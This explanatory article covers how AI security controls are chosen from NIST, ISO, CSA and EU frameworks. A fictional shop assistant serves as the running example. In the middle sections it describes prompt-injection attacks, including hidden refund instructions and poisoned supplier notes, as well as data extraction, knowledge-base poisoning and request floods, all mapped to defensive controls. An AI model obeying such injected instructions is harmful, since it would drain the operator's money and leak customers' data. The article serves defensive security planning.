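# How security control catalogues for AI systems are selected and justified

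## What control catalogues are and who chooses their contents

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard, stated so that someone can check whether it is in place. For example, "Review staff access to customer data every quarter and withdraw any that is no longer needed" is a control because an auditor can ask to see the reviews. "Keep customer data safe" is an aim, since it doesn't name a specific safeguard to check.

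A control catalogue is a published list of controls from which organisations select. One of the longest is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, from the US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue dates from 2005 and was not originally written with chatbots in mind. Other standards bodies, trade associations and software vendors also publish catalogues, some of them written specifically for artificial intelligence. SP 800-53 has more than a thousand entries, far more than any one system is likely to need, so people have to choose among them. Some choose on behalf of others and publish their selection as a baseline, an overlay or a profile.

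A fictional shop can illustrate the choices involved. It runs a customer-support assistant, built on a large language model, that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, consults a knowledge base of shop policies and issues refunds. The assistant is exposed to a real kind of attack called prompt injection, in which a customer's message contains text written to steer the model. Because the assistant can issue refunds, such an attack could lose the shop money.

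### One control, from catalogue to running system

The control most relevant to those refunds is AC-06, Least Privilege (AC-6 in older documents). In it, NIST tells organisations to allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The shop's assistant is a process acting on behalf of a customer, so it should be able to open only that customer's orders, and its refund function should have no more access than the job requires.

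The catalogue entry for AC-06 includes an explanatory discussion, a list of related controls and ten enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen or extend the control. Some enhancements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-06(07), for example, an organisation reviews the privileges it has granted, and it decides how often and for which classes of user. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, from the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families, including 131 in the Access Control family. Organisations are not obliged to adopt a control or enhancement just because it is in the catalogue.

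A baseline is a ready-made subset of the catalogue for systems of a given impact level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three for security, labelled low, moderate and high, and a separate one for privacy. To find the right security baseline, an organisation asks how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates each loss low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (severe or catastrophic). The system then takes the highest of the three ratings:

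impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

NIST selects a system's baseline by its highest impact rating for confidentiality, integrity or availability. It calls this the high water mark and uses it because a compromise of one objective usually ends up affecting the others. AC-06, the control on least privilege, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Its enhancement AC-06(03), on network access to privileged commands, is only in the high baseline, and three other AC-06 enhancements are in no baseline.

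If the shop judges that a leak of customers' addresses would be serious, the assistant is a moderate-impact system and its baseline includes AC-06, least privilege. If the shop rates all three losses as limited, the assistant gets the low baseline, which omits AC-06, and it can still issue refunds. The shop can add the control itself, but someone there has to think of it.

An overlay is a set of controls selected and adapted from a catalogue for one technology or use. It may add, change or drop controls and fill in details the catalogue leaves blank, so it may be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST has begun a series of overlays for AI, which it derives from a taxonomy of known attacks. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers two uses, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

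The outline leaves the requirement in AC-06 unchanged and adds a new discussion, in which NIST says that least privilege applies to machines, services and AI agents as well as to people. NIST advises organisations to consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, and restricting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry cites two attack identifiers from the taxonomy to show what the control is meant to counter. For RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, NIST also fills in a blank in the control, specifying scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. NIST assumes throughout that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. Six of the outline's eleven worked entries are controls that are not in that baseline.

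A profile selects or annotates a framework's outcomes for one community or technology. An outcome is a result that an organisation can choose how to reach. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes, and the closest one to AC-06 is PR.AA-05, which calls for access permissions to be managed and reviewed in line with least privilege. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) annotates the framework for AI and proposes priorities among its outcomes. An organisation can learn from the profile what to consider about access when the user is an AI system, but it still needs a catalogue to find a control that an auditor could test.

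Tailoring means adding, removing or adjusting controls to fit a particular system. The shop might fill the blank in AC-06(07) with "monthly". It might decide that AC-06 applies to the order database and the refund function but has little to do with the public knowledge base. If its payment software cannot limit what the assistant refunds, the shop might have an employee approve each refund instead. NIST calls such a substitute a compensating control and expects it to give equivalent or comparable protection.

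### Three decisions by different people

Catalogue writers decide which controls to make available. They write for systems they'll never see, and they lose little by including a control that most readers will ignore. Those who write a baseline, overlay or profile decide what a whole class of systems probably needs. They know the technology, or at least the level of harm, but not the particular installation. NIST explicitly says that overlays are for groups of systems, and that an organisation fitting controls to a single system should use tailoring. The organisation that runs the system decides which controls to put in place and pay for.

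People often confuse including a control in a catalogue, selecting it for a baseline, and adopting it. "NIST recommends it" may mean only that a control is somewhere in SP 800-53, and "we follow SP 800-53" leaves open which of a thousand entries the speaker has adopted. These decisions are often made separately. In August 2025 NIST added one control and two enhancements to the catalogue, but the baselines did not change, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page it still updates. Organizations can also adopt controls that are outside the baselines. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) added AC-06(06) and AC-06(08) to its access-control standard, though neither is in any NIST security baseline, and it has an item of its own under AC-06(07). FedRAMP fills in one of the catalogue's blanks in advance. AC-06(02) requires people to use ordinary accounts for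 ordinary work, and FedRAMP specifies that this rule covers users with access to "all security functions".

Catalogues also differ in what they list as a separate control. The AI part of Microsoft's cloud security benchmark has a separate control, AI-4, "Apply least privilege for agent functions". NIST covers similar ground by adding a discussion to an existing control, AC-06. A shop could put the same restriction on its refund function under either catalogue, so a longer list of AI controls isn't necessarily more demanding.

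### The main catalogues that apply to AI

The table covers the documents an organisation is most likely to encounter. The Cyber AI Profile annotates outcomes and the EU's AI Act is legislation, so neither is strictly a catalogue, but both influence which controls organisations choose.

| Document and current version | Issuer | Size | Legal force | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 (August 2025) | NIST | 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families | A minimum set is mandatory for US federal systems, national security systems aside; voluntary for others | Any organisation, US federal agencies first |
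| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, Annex A | International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission | 38 controls | Voluntary; organisations can seek certification | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
| AI Controls Matrix (July 2025, updated October 2025) | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | 243 control objectives in 18 domains | Voluntary | Model, platform, application and cloud providers, and their customers |
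| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 (preliminary draft, December 2025) | NIST | Three focus areas, arranged by the outcomes of Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Voluntary; not final | Organisations that use AI, defend themselves with it or face attackers who use it |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, Articles 8 to 15 | European Union | Eight articles of legal requirements | Binding for high-risk systems, with duties that apply in stages | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |

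The documents' sizes are a poor guide to how much work each involves. SP 800-53 covers topics from passwords to power cables, and most of it is not specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, so many of its 38 controls concern policies, roles and impact assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) extends the association's earlier matrix for cloud computing and has different guidelines for each of five roles. The shop would count as an "AI customer" if it bought its assistant ready-made and as an "application provider" if it built the assistant on someone else's model. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, written for version 1.1 of the matrix, cover the same number of domains.

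Unlike the rest, the AI Act sets requirements and leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. The Act does not list retail customer support as a high-risk use, so Articles 8 to 15 would probably not bind the shop's assistant. The Act's separate rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system would still matter to it.

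Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlay project that began as COSAiS is therefore now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, though documents from before the order keep their old wording. One of its five planned use cases, assistants built on large language models, closely fits the shop. But as of 20 October 2026, the project's page had a concept paper and the January outline for predictive AI, and no public draft of any overlay. The finished overlays will not be binding by themselves, since NIST does not require organisations to use them. For now the shop would have to work from the general catalogue or another publisher's list.

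### Why the choice needs reasons

Every control takes time or money. Even a written policy needs someone to draft it and keep it up to date, and if an employee approves each refund, the shop pays wages and its customers wait. NIST includes cost, schedule and performance among the factors to weigh when tailoring a baseline. It assumes that organisations have the structure and resources to implement its baselines, but concedes in a footnote that small businesses may not. A shop that adopts the whole moderate baseline may spend its budget on controls that do little for a support assistant and have nothing left for more useful ones.

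Leaving a control out can do more harm. The shop might encrypt its order database, require strong passwords from staff and log every transaction, but skip least privilege. A customer could then send a message with hidden instructions to refund a stranger's order to a new card, and the assistant could comply because its account has permission to issue such refunds. The shop would lose the money even though the encryption, passwords and logging all worked as designed.

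Organisations may also be tempted to treat a published list as complete. The evidence that they do so is indirect, mostly warnings from publishers. NIST states that no single set of controls addresses every concern in every situation. Its baselines do not account for malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced attackers), and an organisation that faces either probably needs more controls. In the outline for predictive AI, NIST tells reviewers that its list is unfinished, names 48 further candidates and asks whether AI needs controls that are not in SP 800-53.

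NIST requires an organisation that removes a control from its baseline to record why, and a responsible official must approve the plan that contains the explanation. NIST has no such requirement for controls that were never in the baseline, so a shop that rates its assistant as low-impact can leave out AC-06 without recording why.

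## Setting the scope and deriving controls from attacks

The shop can't work out which controls its assistant needs until it has decided what counts as the assistant and who is likely to attack it. Before a team that derives controls from attacks consults a catalogue, it has to define the system and its parts, the attackers it wants to resist, the attacks in scope, and the safeguards it assumes are already there. It records these decisions in a scope statement, which should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether it covers a given attack.

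### What goes into a scope statement

The assistant uses a language model that a vendor runs and the shop rents access to. The shop writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and maintains the knowledge base. Ordinary software connects the model to the order database and the refund function. The shop could reasonably put everything in scope except the model itself, which it cannot inspect or retrain. It should write that exclusion down, because someone could still tamper with the model's training, and the shop is relying on the vendor to prevent it.

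"Hackers" is too vague to describe the attackers. The shop might list customers with ordinary accounts, suppliers whose product notes end up in the knowledge base, and anyone who can rent enough machines to flood the website. It might leave out dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services. That could be sensible for a shop of its size, but NIST's baselines leave these attackers out too, so nobody would have chosen any of the shop's controls to counter them.

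Most of the attacks can be worked out from a list of the system's parts and its possible attackers. A customer can type anything into the chat but cannot edit a knowledge-base article. A supplier may never use the chat but can submit a product note containing a false statement. Neither can steal the model, because the shop doesn't have a copy.

The assumed safeguards deserve the most suspicion. Suppose the shop spends less on preventing diverted refunds because someone there believes that the payment provider sends refunds only to the card that paid. If that belief is wrong, an attacker may be able to divert a refund to a new card, while anyone relying on the shop's document will think this is impossible. Each assumption should therefore be recorded with the name of the person who checked it and the date.

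### How the assumed attacker changes the list

The theft of model weights shows most clearly how much the choice of controls depends on the attacker. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five categories by their resources. The weakest is roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000. The middle category, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, is about ten people with several months and up to $1 million. The strongest is a priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

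The RAND team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably thwart the matching category of attacker, and the recommended safeguards increase with each level. An organisation that worries about syndicates and insiders needs a programme to detect disloyal staff. One that worries about the most capable states also needs isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Those last measures would be far more than needed against a lone amateur, so whether they belong on a list depends on the attacker.

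The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework expresses its security recommendations as RAND levels, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The budgets are from 2024, though, and if AI tools now let one person do the work of ten, they overstate the cost of a given attack. The levels would also be of little direct use to the shop, because they concern the theft of model weights and the shop has none.

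A scale based on access suits the shop better than one based on money, since a prompt injection costs nothing to type. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, classify attackers partly by what they can control. For generative AI they list four capabilities:

- **Query access:** the attacker can send requests to the model.
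- **Resource control:** the attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running.
- **Training data control:** the attacker can insert or change some of the examples the model learns from.
- **Model control:** the attacker can change the model's parameters, for example through a public service for fine-tuning it.

The shop's customers have query access and its suppliers have some resource control. The other two capabilities are mainly the vendor's concern. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know, from full knowledge of the model's workings ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"). Customers' ignorance of the model gives the shop little protection. Researchers have found text that overrides the safety training of openly available models and also works on closed ones, so a customer can copy an attack that someone else needed inside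 knowledge to develop.

### The taxonomy NIST starts from

The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier. Identifiers beginning with NISTAML.01 concern availability, .02 integrity, .03 privacy, .04 misuse of the model and .05 the supply chain. For example, NISTAML.031 is model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model's design or parameters by querying it. The 2025 edition introduced the index of attacks. In a presentation of that edition, Vassilev said the index allows precise references to attacks and could help companies build products that check compliance.

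An identifier often names a technique rather than the harm it causes. The index lists prompt injection by a user (NISTAML.018) under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. At the shop, this technique could take money or reveal a stranger's address, and a cap on refunds would not protect the address. A team that writes only one control for NISTAML.018 has probably left some of these harms unaddressed.

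Vassilev and colleagues compiled the taxonomy from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. It covers the most widely studied attacks that currently work, along with known mitigations and their limits. It does not survey the whole field, which produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, which the authors consider specific to each application. The shop can therefore use the taxonomy to learn that prompt injection exists and how it works, but has to decide for itself how many wrongful refunds to accept.

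### How NIST gets from attacks to controls

NIST's overlays for AI are the most fully described attempt so far to turn this taxonomy into a list of controls. The January 2026 outline for predictive AI describes three steps. NIST maps the attacks and mitigations in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline, and then tailors the controls to the use case.

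The outline's two use cases replace four in an earlier concept paper. In one, a model forecasts equipment failures from sensor readings and creates maintenance orders. In the other, a model reads job applicants' résumés, predicts who will do well and does the first round of screening. Either model may run on the company's own machines or in a vendor's cloud, and the company updates it as results from repairs or hires come in.

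The two systems face different attackers. Only someone with access to the sensors or their data can feed false readings to the maintenance model, but anyone can submit a résumé. A job applicant can therefore easily attempt evasion, which means altering an input so that the model misjudges it. NIST plans to tailor the controls to each use case, but none of the worked entries yet distinguishes between use cases.

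Every entry follows the same template. It begins with the control's identifier and name and whether the control is in the moderate baseline. It then lists the stages of the system's life at which the control applies (training, deployment, maintenance or all of them) and any assumptions. The next part is the tailoring, which may fill in blanks, change the control's wording, add to its discussion, or suggest related controls and references. The entry ends with the identifiers of the relevant attacks. The table gives the eleven worked examples, with the attacks described in words instead of by identifier.

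| Control | In moderate baseline | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Evasion |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
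| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Evasion |
| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring (denial of service) | No | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Privacy attacks, including model extraction |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Model extraction |

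Poisoning here means tampering with the training data or the model itself. NIST adds to the discussion of all eleven controls but does not change their requirements, so an organisation that has actually implemented the moderate baseline would gain six new controls and advice on the other five.

The links between attacks and controls vary in quality. SC-07(10), which is meant to stop data leaking out, is clearly relevant to attacks that extract data, and NIST supports the link with a passage from the taxonomy. The link for SC-05(03) is harder to follow. It protects against denial of service, but the only attack NIST cites for it is model extraction, which is a breach of privacy. The two may be connected, because extraction takes many queries, and Vassilev and colleagues mention limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones among the defences. But much of NIST's discussion of SC-05(03) is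 about degraded performance, which is closer to the taxonomy's energy-latency attack, an availability attack that needs only query access. The template has a space for the attack's identifier but none for an explanation, so a reviewer has to guess how the control would hinder the attack.

Readers can use the identifiers to look for gaps. The index for predictive AI contains 15 distinct attacks below the level of the broad categories, and the eleven examples cite ten of them. The five with no control so far include energy-latency attacks and backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker plants a trigger during training that later produces a chosen wrong answer. These gaps may well close, since NIST presents the eleven examples as illustrations of the intended level of detail and has many more controls in mind.

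### The 48 candidates and the timetable

The outline lists its 48 further candidates only by identifier and name, but a reader who knows the taxonomy can work out why some of them are there. SI-19(06) is differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it as a defence against attacks that reconstruct training data or reveal whose records were in it. SR-04, on provenance, fits their advice to track where models and data come from.

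Others are more puzzling. PE-09(02) calls for automatic voltage controls, which protect equipment from swings in the power supply. These might matter to an organisation that trains models on expensive hardware, but so would they to any data centre, and NIST intends the overlay to contain only controls for risks specific to using predictive AI. PT-06 concerns the public notices that US agencies must issue about certain records of individuals. It may be a sound legal requirement for an agency that screens job applicants, but publishing a notice wouldn't stop any attack in the taxonomy.

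NIST issued the outline for discussion at a workshop and wants comments on it, so it would be unfair to treat this list as a finished selection. NIST also plans to revisit its assumption about the moderate baseline and invites alternatives. Still, nobody outside NIST can tell whether voltage controls came from the mapping or were added for another reason. Commenters therefore have to work out the case for each candidate control before they can argue against it, which NIST could have avoided by including a one-sentence justification for each.

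NIST's overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one use case early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it planned to have drafts of the method overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026. Drafts on generative AI, AI developers and AI agents were to follow through 2026 and 2027, with the whole series final in 2027 if resources allowed. More than three months after the June target, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still had no draft.

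NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as AI that creates content in response to prompts, and agents as systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. The shop's assistant writes replies and issues refunds, so it arguably fits both descriptions. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in such cases, but the volume on agents, which the shop would need, is the last in the planned series.

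### A mapping that gives reasons for its exclusions

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by the US non-profit MITRE, took more care over its exclusions when it mapped the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer systems. The Cloud Controls Matrix is the forerunner of the Alliance's matrix for AI. The Center's document *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope* explains what the team left out and why.

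The team's main exclusion was policy, because it wanted controls that act directly on an attacker's technique. It counted blocking USB devices and backing up data, but not writing a backup policy. It also left out controls that only monitor, and gave no weight to the possibility that an attacker who expects to be watched might give up or change tactics. Finally, it excluded techniques that attackers use before they get into a system, such as reconnaissance.

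The team then gave a decision and a reason for each of the matrix's 17 domains. It excluded four domains entirely: audit, governance, incident management, and change control and configuration management. Most of the others are partly in scope. Under encryption, for example, the team included the control for protecting stored and transmitted data but excluded those for managing policy. The table marks human resources as in scope, but the reason beside it is that the domain consists of policy and procedural controls, "which are out of scope". One of the two entries must be wrong, and readers can see this only because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published its reasons.

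The Center's rules would remove several of NIST's eleven worked examples, including CM-02 and CM-04, which belong to configuration management, and SI-04(02), a monitoring control. The selections differ because the Center wanted to know which controls directly block a known technique, while NIST is assembling a set for organisations to put in place. A reader who takes the Center's mapping for a list of everything worth having could wrongly conclude that change control adds nothing to security. That mistake would be serious for the shop, because one of its four attacks depends on nobody reviewing a change.

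### Four attacks on the shop's assistant

A customer pastes a long complaint into the chat, with an instruction to refund a different order hidden in it. Vassilev and colleagues call this a direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018) because the attacker is the person using the system. If the instruction were instead in a supplier's product note that the assistant read to answer an innocent customer's question, the attack would be indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). Both attacks work because the model receives its instructions and its data through one channel and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

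Two controls could apply here. AC-06, least privilege, limits what the refund function can do on behalf of this customer. SI-10, Information Input Validation, requires the organisation to check that inputs are valid. That is easy for a date field but hard for a complaint, because a malicious one can still be ordinary English. The shop would do better to apply SI-10 to the request that the model sends to the refund function, where it can check whether the order belongs to this customer and whether the amount is no more than the customer paid. Vassilev and colleagues point out that current defences against prompt injection don't stop every technique, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that such attacks are possible. The shop should therefore rely mainly on limits that hold even when an injection succeeds.

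An attacker may try to extract another customer's data, for example by posing as a courier and asking for a stranger's address. The closest entry in the taxonomy is NISTAML.039, in which an attacker makes the system leak private information from a restricted resource that the system can reach. The natural control is AC-03, Access Enforcement, which requires a system to enforce the access that the organisation has approved.

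AC-03 helps only if the order database checks the access of the customer in the conversation. If the assistant logs in with its own account, and the shop has approved that account to read every order, the database will return the stranger's address even though AC-03 is working as written. An auditor who checked only whether access enforcement was switched on would miss this problem.

**False entries in the knowledge base.** A supplier slips a line into a product note saying that its goods can be returned without proof of purchase. The assistant reads the note and starts approving refunds on that basis. Vassilev and colleagues discuss knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection. Data poisoning, NISTAML.013, sounds similar but means tampering with the examples a model learns from, and the shop doesn't train a model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe research in which a single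 crafted document made a system serve an attacker's aims.

CM-03, Configuration Change Control, requires someone to review proposed changes and approve or reject them. The shop has to decide whether a knowledge-base article about returns counts as configuration. The assistant acts on the article's contents, so an edit can change the system's behaviour just as a code change can, but many organisations would treat the article as content that staff can edit freely. SI-10(05), an enhancement of SI-10, could also help. It restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and is among NIST's 48 candidates.

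In a request flood, an attacker sends thousands of messages until real customers can't get through. If the vendor charges by use, the shop may see a higher bill before it notices the outage. The obvious control is SC-05, Denial-of-Service Protection, which lets the shop specify the kinds of event to guard against and the measures to use. The shop should include both large volumes of messages and small numbers of messages written to make the model do a lot of computation. Vassilev and colleagues include attacks that increase computation in their taxonomy, but leave plain traffic floods, which target the platform, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

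The next table sets the five controls against NIST's three security baselines and the January outline.

| Control | Attack on the assistant | Security baselines that include it | Place in NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-03, Access Enforcement | Extraction of another customer's data | Low, moderate, high | Candidate |
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Hidden instructions that trigger refunds | Moderate, high | Worked example |
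| CM-03, Configuration Change Control | False entries in the knowledge base | Moderate, high | Candidate |
| SC-05, Denial-of-Service Protection | Request floods | Low, moderate, high | Candidate |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Hidden instructions, false entries | Moderate, high | Candidate |

All five controls are in the moderate baseline, so the shop already has them if it accepts NIST's assumption. But each of the four attacks could still succeed with all five nominally in place. The database could check the wrong identity, the knowledge base could fall outside change control, and input validation could apply to the web forms but not to the model's requests. The shop still has to decide how each control applies to the assistant, and the attacks show which identity, changes and inputs matter.

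The assumption also has to be true. If the shop rated its assistant as low-impact, its baseline would include only AC-03 and SC-05, and it would have to justify the other three controls itself. A small business that has never applied a NIST baseline would have to justify all five. Either business could read an entire overlay without learning that it lacked least privilege.

The shop also can't borrow NIST's reasons along with its controls. The outline includes AC-06 to counter poisoning, because giving fewer people and programs access to the training data and the model leaves fewer chances to tamper with them. The shop wants AC-06 because of prompt injection, which is in the generative part of the taxonomy, not the predictive part. "NIST selected it for AI" would therefore be a poor entry in the shop's records, since the shop has a different justification for the control.

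The shop has a reason to consider two controls outside the baseline, though it has yet to weigh their cost and effectiveness. SI-15, Information Output Filtering, is in none of the three security baselines, but it is on NIST's candidate list and might catch a stranger's address before it reaches the chat window. SC-05(03) would add monitoring for denial-of-service attacks.

### Attacks that are not in the taxonomy

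A method that starts from a list of attacks yields controls only for those attacks. Missing the plain request flood matters little, because SC-05 is in every baseline and an organisation with ordinary security would already have it. Errors without an attacker are a more serious gap. The assistant might misread the returns policy and wrongly refund a few hundred orders, costing the shop as much as if a thief had taken the money. No identifier would fit this error, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur outside adversarial use.

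New attacks are the harder problem. The 2025 edition described research on agent security as still at an early stage and gave the subject less than a page. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, that concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December. The January outline draws on the 2025 edition, so anyone who uses the outline to protect an assistant that issues refunds is working from a list that predates much of what NIST now reports about such systems. A new edition is a good reason to review the selection of controls, but an attacker may use a technique in the months before the edition describing it appears.

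More frequent editions would shorten the delay without removing it. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It presented the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their security as they run. A list of controls that an organisation derives once and never revises fits badly with that approach.

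The shop can depend less on the taxonomy by also working backwards from harm. For each thing the assistant can do, the shop could ask what the worst result would be if the assistant did it at the wrong moment, then look for a control that limits the damage whatever the cause. A daily cap on refunds, for example, would limit the loss from a hidden instruction, a planted article, a misread policy or a trick that nobody has yet published, and the shop could justify the cap without citing an attack identifier.

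## Combining controls from existing frameworks

Standards bodies, regulators and companies have published many lists of safeguards for AI, which a team can use as a starting point. Some of these lists cover ordinary errors as well as attacks. The team collects requirements from several frameworks, splits them into single obligations, and merges the equivalent ones. The result is often a crosswalk, a table linking the requirements of one framework to those of another. Some teams then write a shorter list of controls, each linked to its sources.

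Splitting matters because a published requirement often contains several obligations. Suppose one framework requires the shop to log every refund and review the log monthly, and another requires it to keep a record of everything its AI system does. A shop that logs refunds but never reads the log has met only one of the first framework's two obligations. The second framework's requirement overlaps with the first on logging but also covers order lookups. A careful team would write one control for recording all the assistant's actions and another for the monthly review, and would note where each came from.

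Anyone combining controls from existing frameworks must repeatedly judge whether two differently worded controls impose the same requirement. Published methods vary considerably in how this judgement is made and how much of it is reported.

### Counting what documents recommend

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, without trying to merge them into controls (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025). They define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. This is looser than a control because a mitigation doesn't have to be checkable, so the 831 include "avoiding hype".

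The team used purposive sampling, picking documents it considered foundational and widely discussed instead of searching systematically. It began with documents it knew from previous work, followed their references, looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. The 13 documents include NIST's profile for generative AI, a British government paper on frontier AI, a draft EU code of practice and a Californian bill. The scan covers only English documents and leaves out sector-specific measures.

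To sort the mitigations, the team grouped those from four documents, drafted a set of categories, and revised it over three rounds as they found items that didn't fit. The final scheme has four categories and 23 subcategories, and covers 815 of the 831 mitigations: 295 in operational processes, 248 in governance and oversight, 171 in transparency and accountability, and 101 in technical and security measures. The remaining 16 include "safety culture", which is more a condition of an organisation than something it does.

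*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, July 2025), the first version of the scan, gives more detail on using language models to extract mitigations. The team had planned to rely heavily on Anthropic's Claude 4 models and OpenAI's o3. Partway through, it found that the models sometimes missed mitigations, occasionally combined several into one, and occasionally reported mitigations that were not in the document. Team members then reviewed the documents again and audited the whole database. The models were more useful for suggesting which category a mitigation belonged in, because a person accepted or changed every suggestion.

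Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. These errors are still worth checking for in any extraction, whether by people or software. A missed item leaves a gap in the list, two items merged into one make a vague control, and an invented item leads an organisation to try to meet a requirement that nobody published.

The counts reflect what the chosen documents cover. Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations, while risk management has 125 and appears in all 13 documents. But the totals depend heavily on how finely each publisher divides its advice. NIST's profile supplies 203 mitigations and the British paper 170, so two documents account for 45% of the database, while the Californian bill supplies ten. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the totals also depend on where the team drew the boundaries of each subcategory.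 Risk management, for example, includes both a formal method of hazard analysis and the checks a company makes before buying a generative AI system.

How often a measure is recommended also does not show that it works. An author may recommend a measure because an earlier document did, because nobody objects to it, or because it is easy to write down, without anyone having compared systems with and without it. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or adoption, and say that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness or cost. Only nine of the 831 mitigations concern model alignment (methods for making a system follow human values and intentions), although the team regards it as fundamental. The shop could sensibly search the database for ideas, but it would be a mistake to rank them by how often they appear.

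### Merging 154 obligations into 12 controls

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and gives the rules for merging them. The resulting framework is for intelligent transport systems, such as road junctions where AI runs in vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, often under different owners. NIST's framework is a voluntary guide whose four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

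In the first of five phases, the team split these sources into 154 obligations that someone could assess separately. Of these, 55 came from the ISO standard (the 38 controls in Annex A and 17 clauses on running a management system). Another 37 came from the AI Act, after the team left out eight that involve outside bodies such as market surveillance authorities. The remaining 62 came from the 72 subcategories in NIST's framework, after the team left out ten that it considered preparation for governance.

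The team then gave each obligation a set of labels, including its subject, the kind of evidence it calls for, the stage of the system's life, and whether it applies in the vehicle, at the roadside or in the cloud. The labels helped the team find pairs of obligations that might belong together, and it put each pair through three tests.

A pair of obligations passes the intent test if both name the same object, such as a dataset or a risk register, and require the same action on it. A pair that fails is never merged, however similar the wording. A pair passes the evidence test if one document would satisfy an assessor checking either obligation. A pair can fail this test and still be merged, but the control then needs more than one document. A pair passes the strictness test if everyone who meets one obligation also meets the other.

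Strictness has a simple mathematical form. Let S(a) be the set of all the ways to satisfy obligation a. Then:

a is stricter than b if S(a) is a proper subset of S(b)

A rule to review staff access every month is stricter than a rule to review it every quarter, because anyone who follows the monthly rule also meets the quarterly one. Butt and colleagues would make the monthly rule the control and link the quarterly one to it. If two rules can be met in exactly the same ways, either wording will do. If each rule can be met without meeting the other, the control has to require both.

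The EU's rules are often the strictest. The ISO standard and NIST cover documentation in general terms, while Annex IV of the AI Act lists what a technical file must contain, so the merged control uses Annex IV as its minimum. Requirements for human oversight are harder to combine. The Act describes the means of intervention in detail, while the ISO standard, on the team's reading, requires documented management of the same function. An organisation could do either without the other, so the oversight controls require both.

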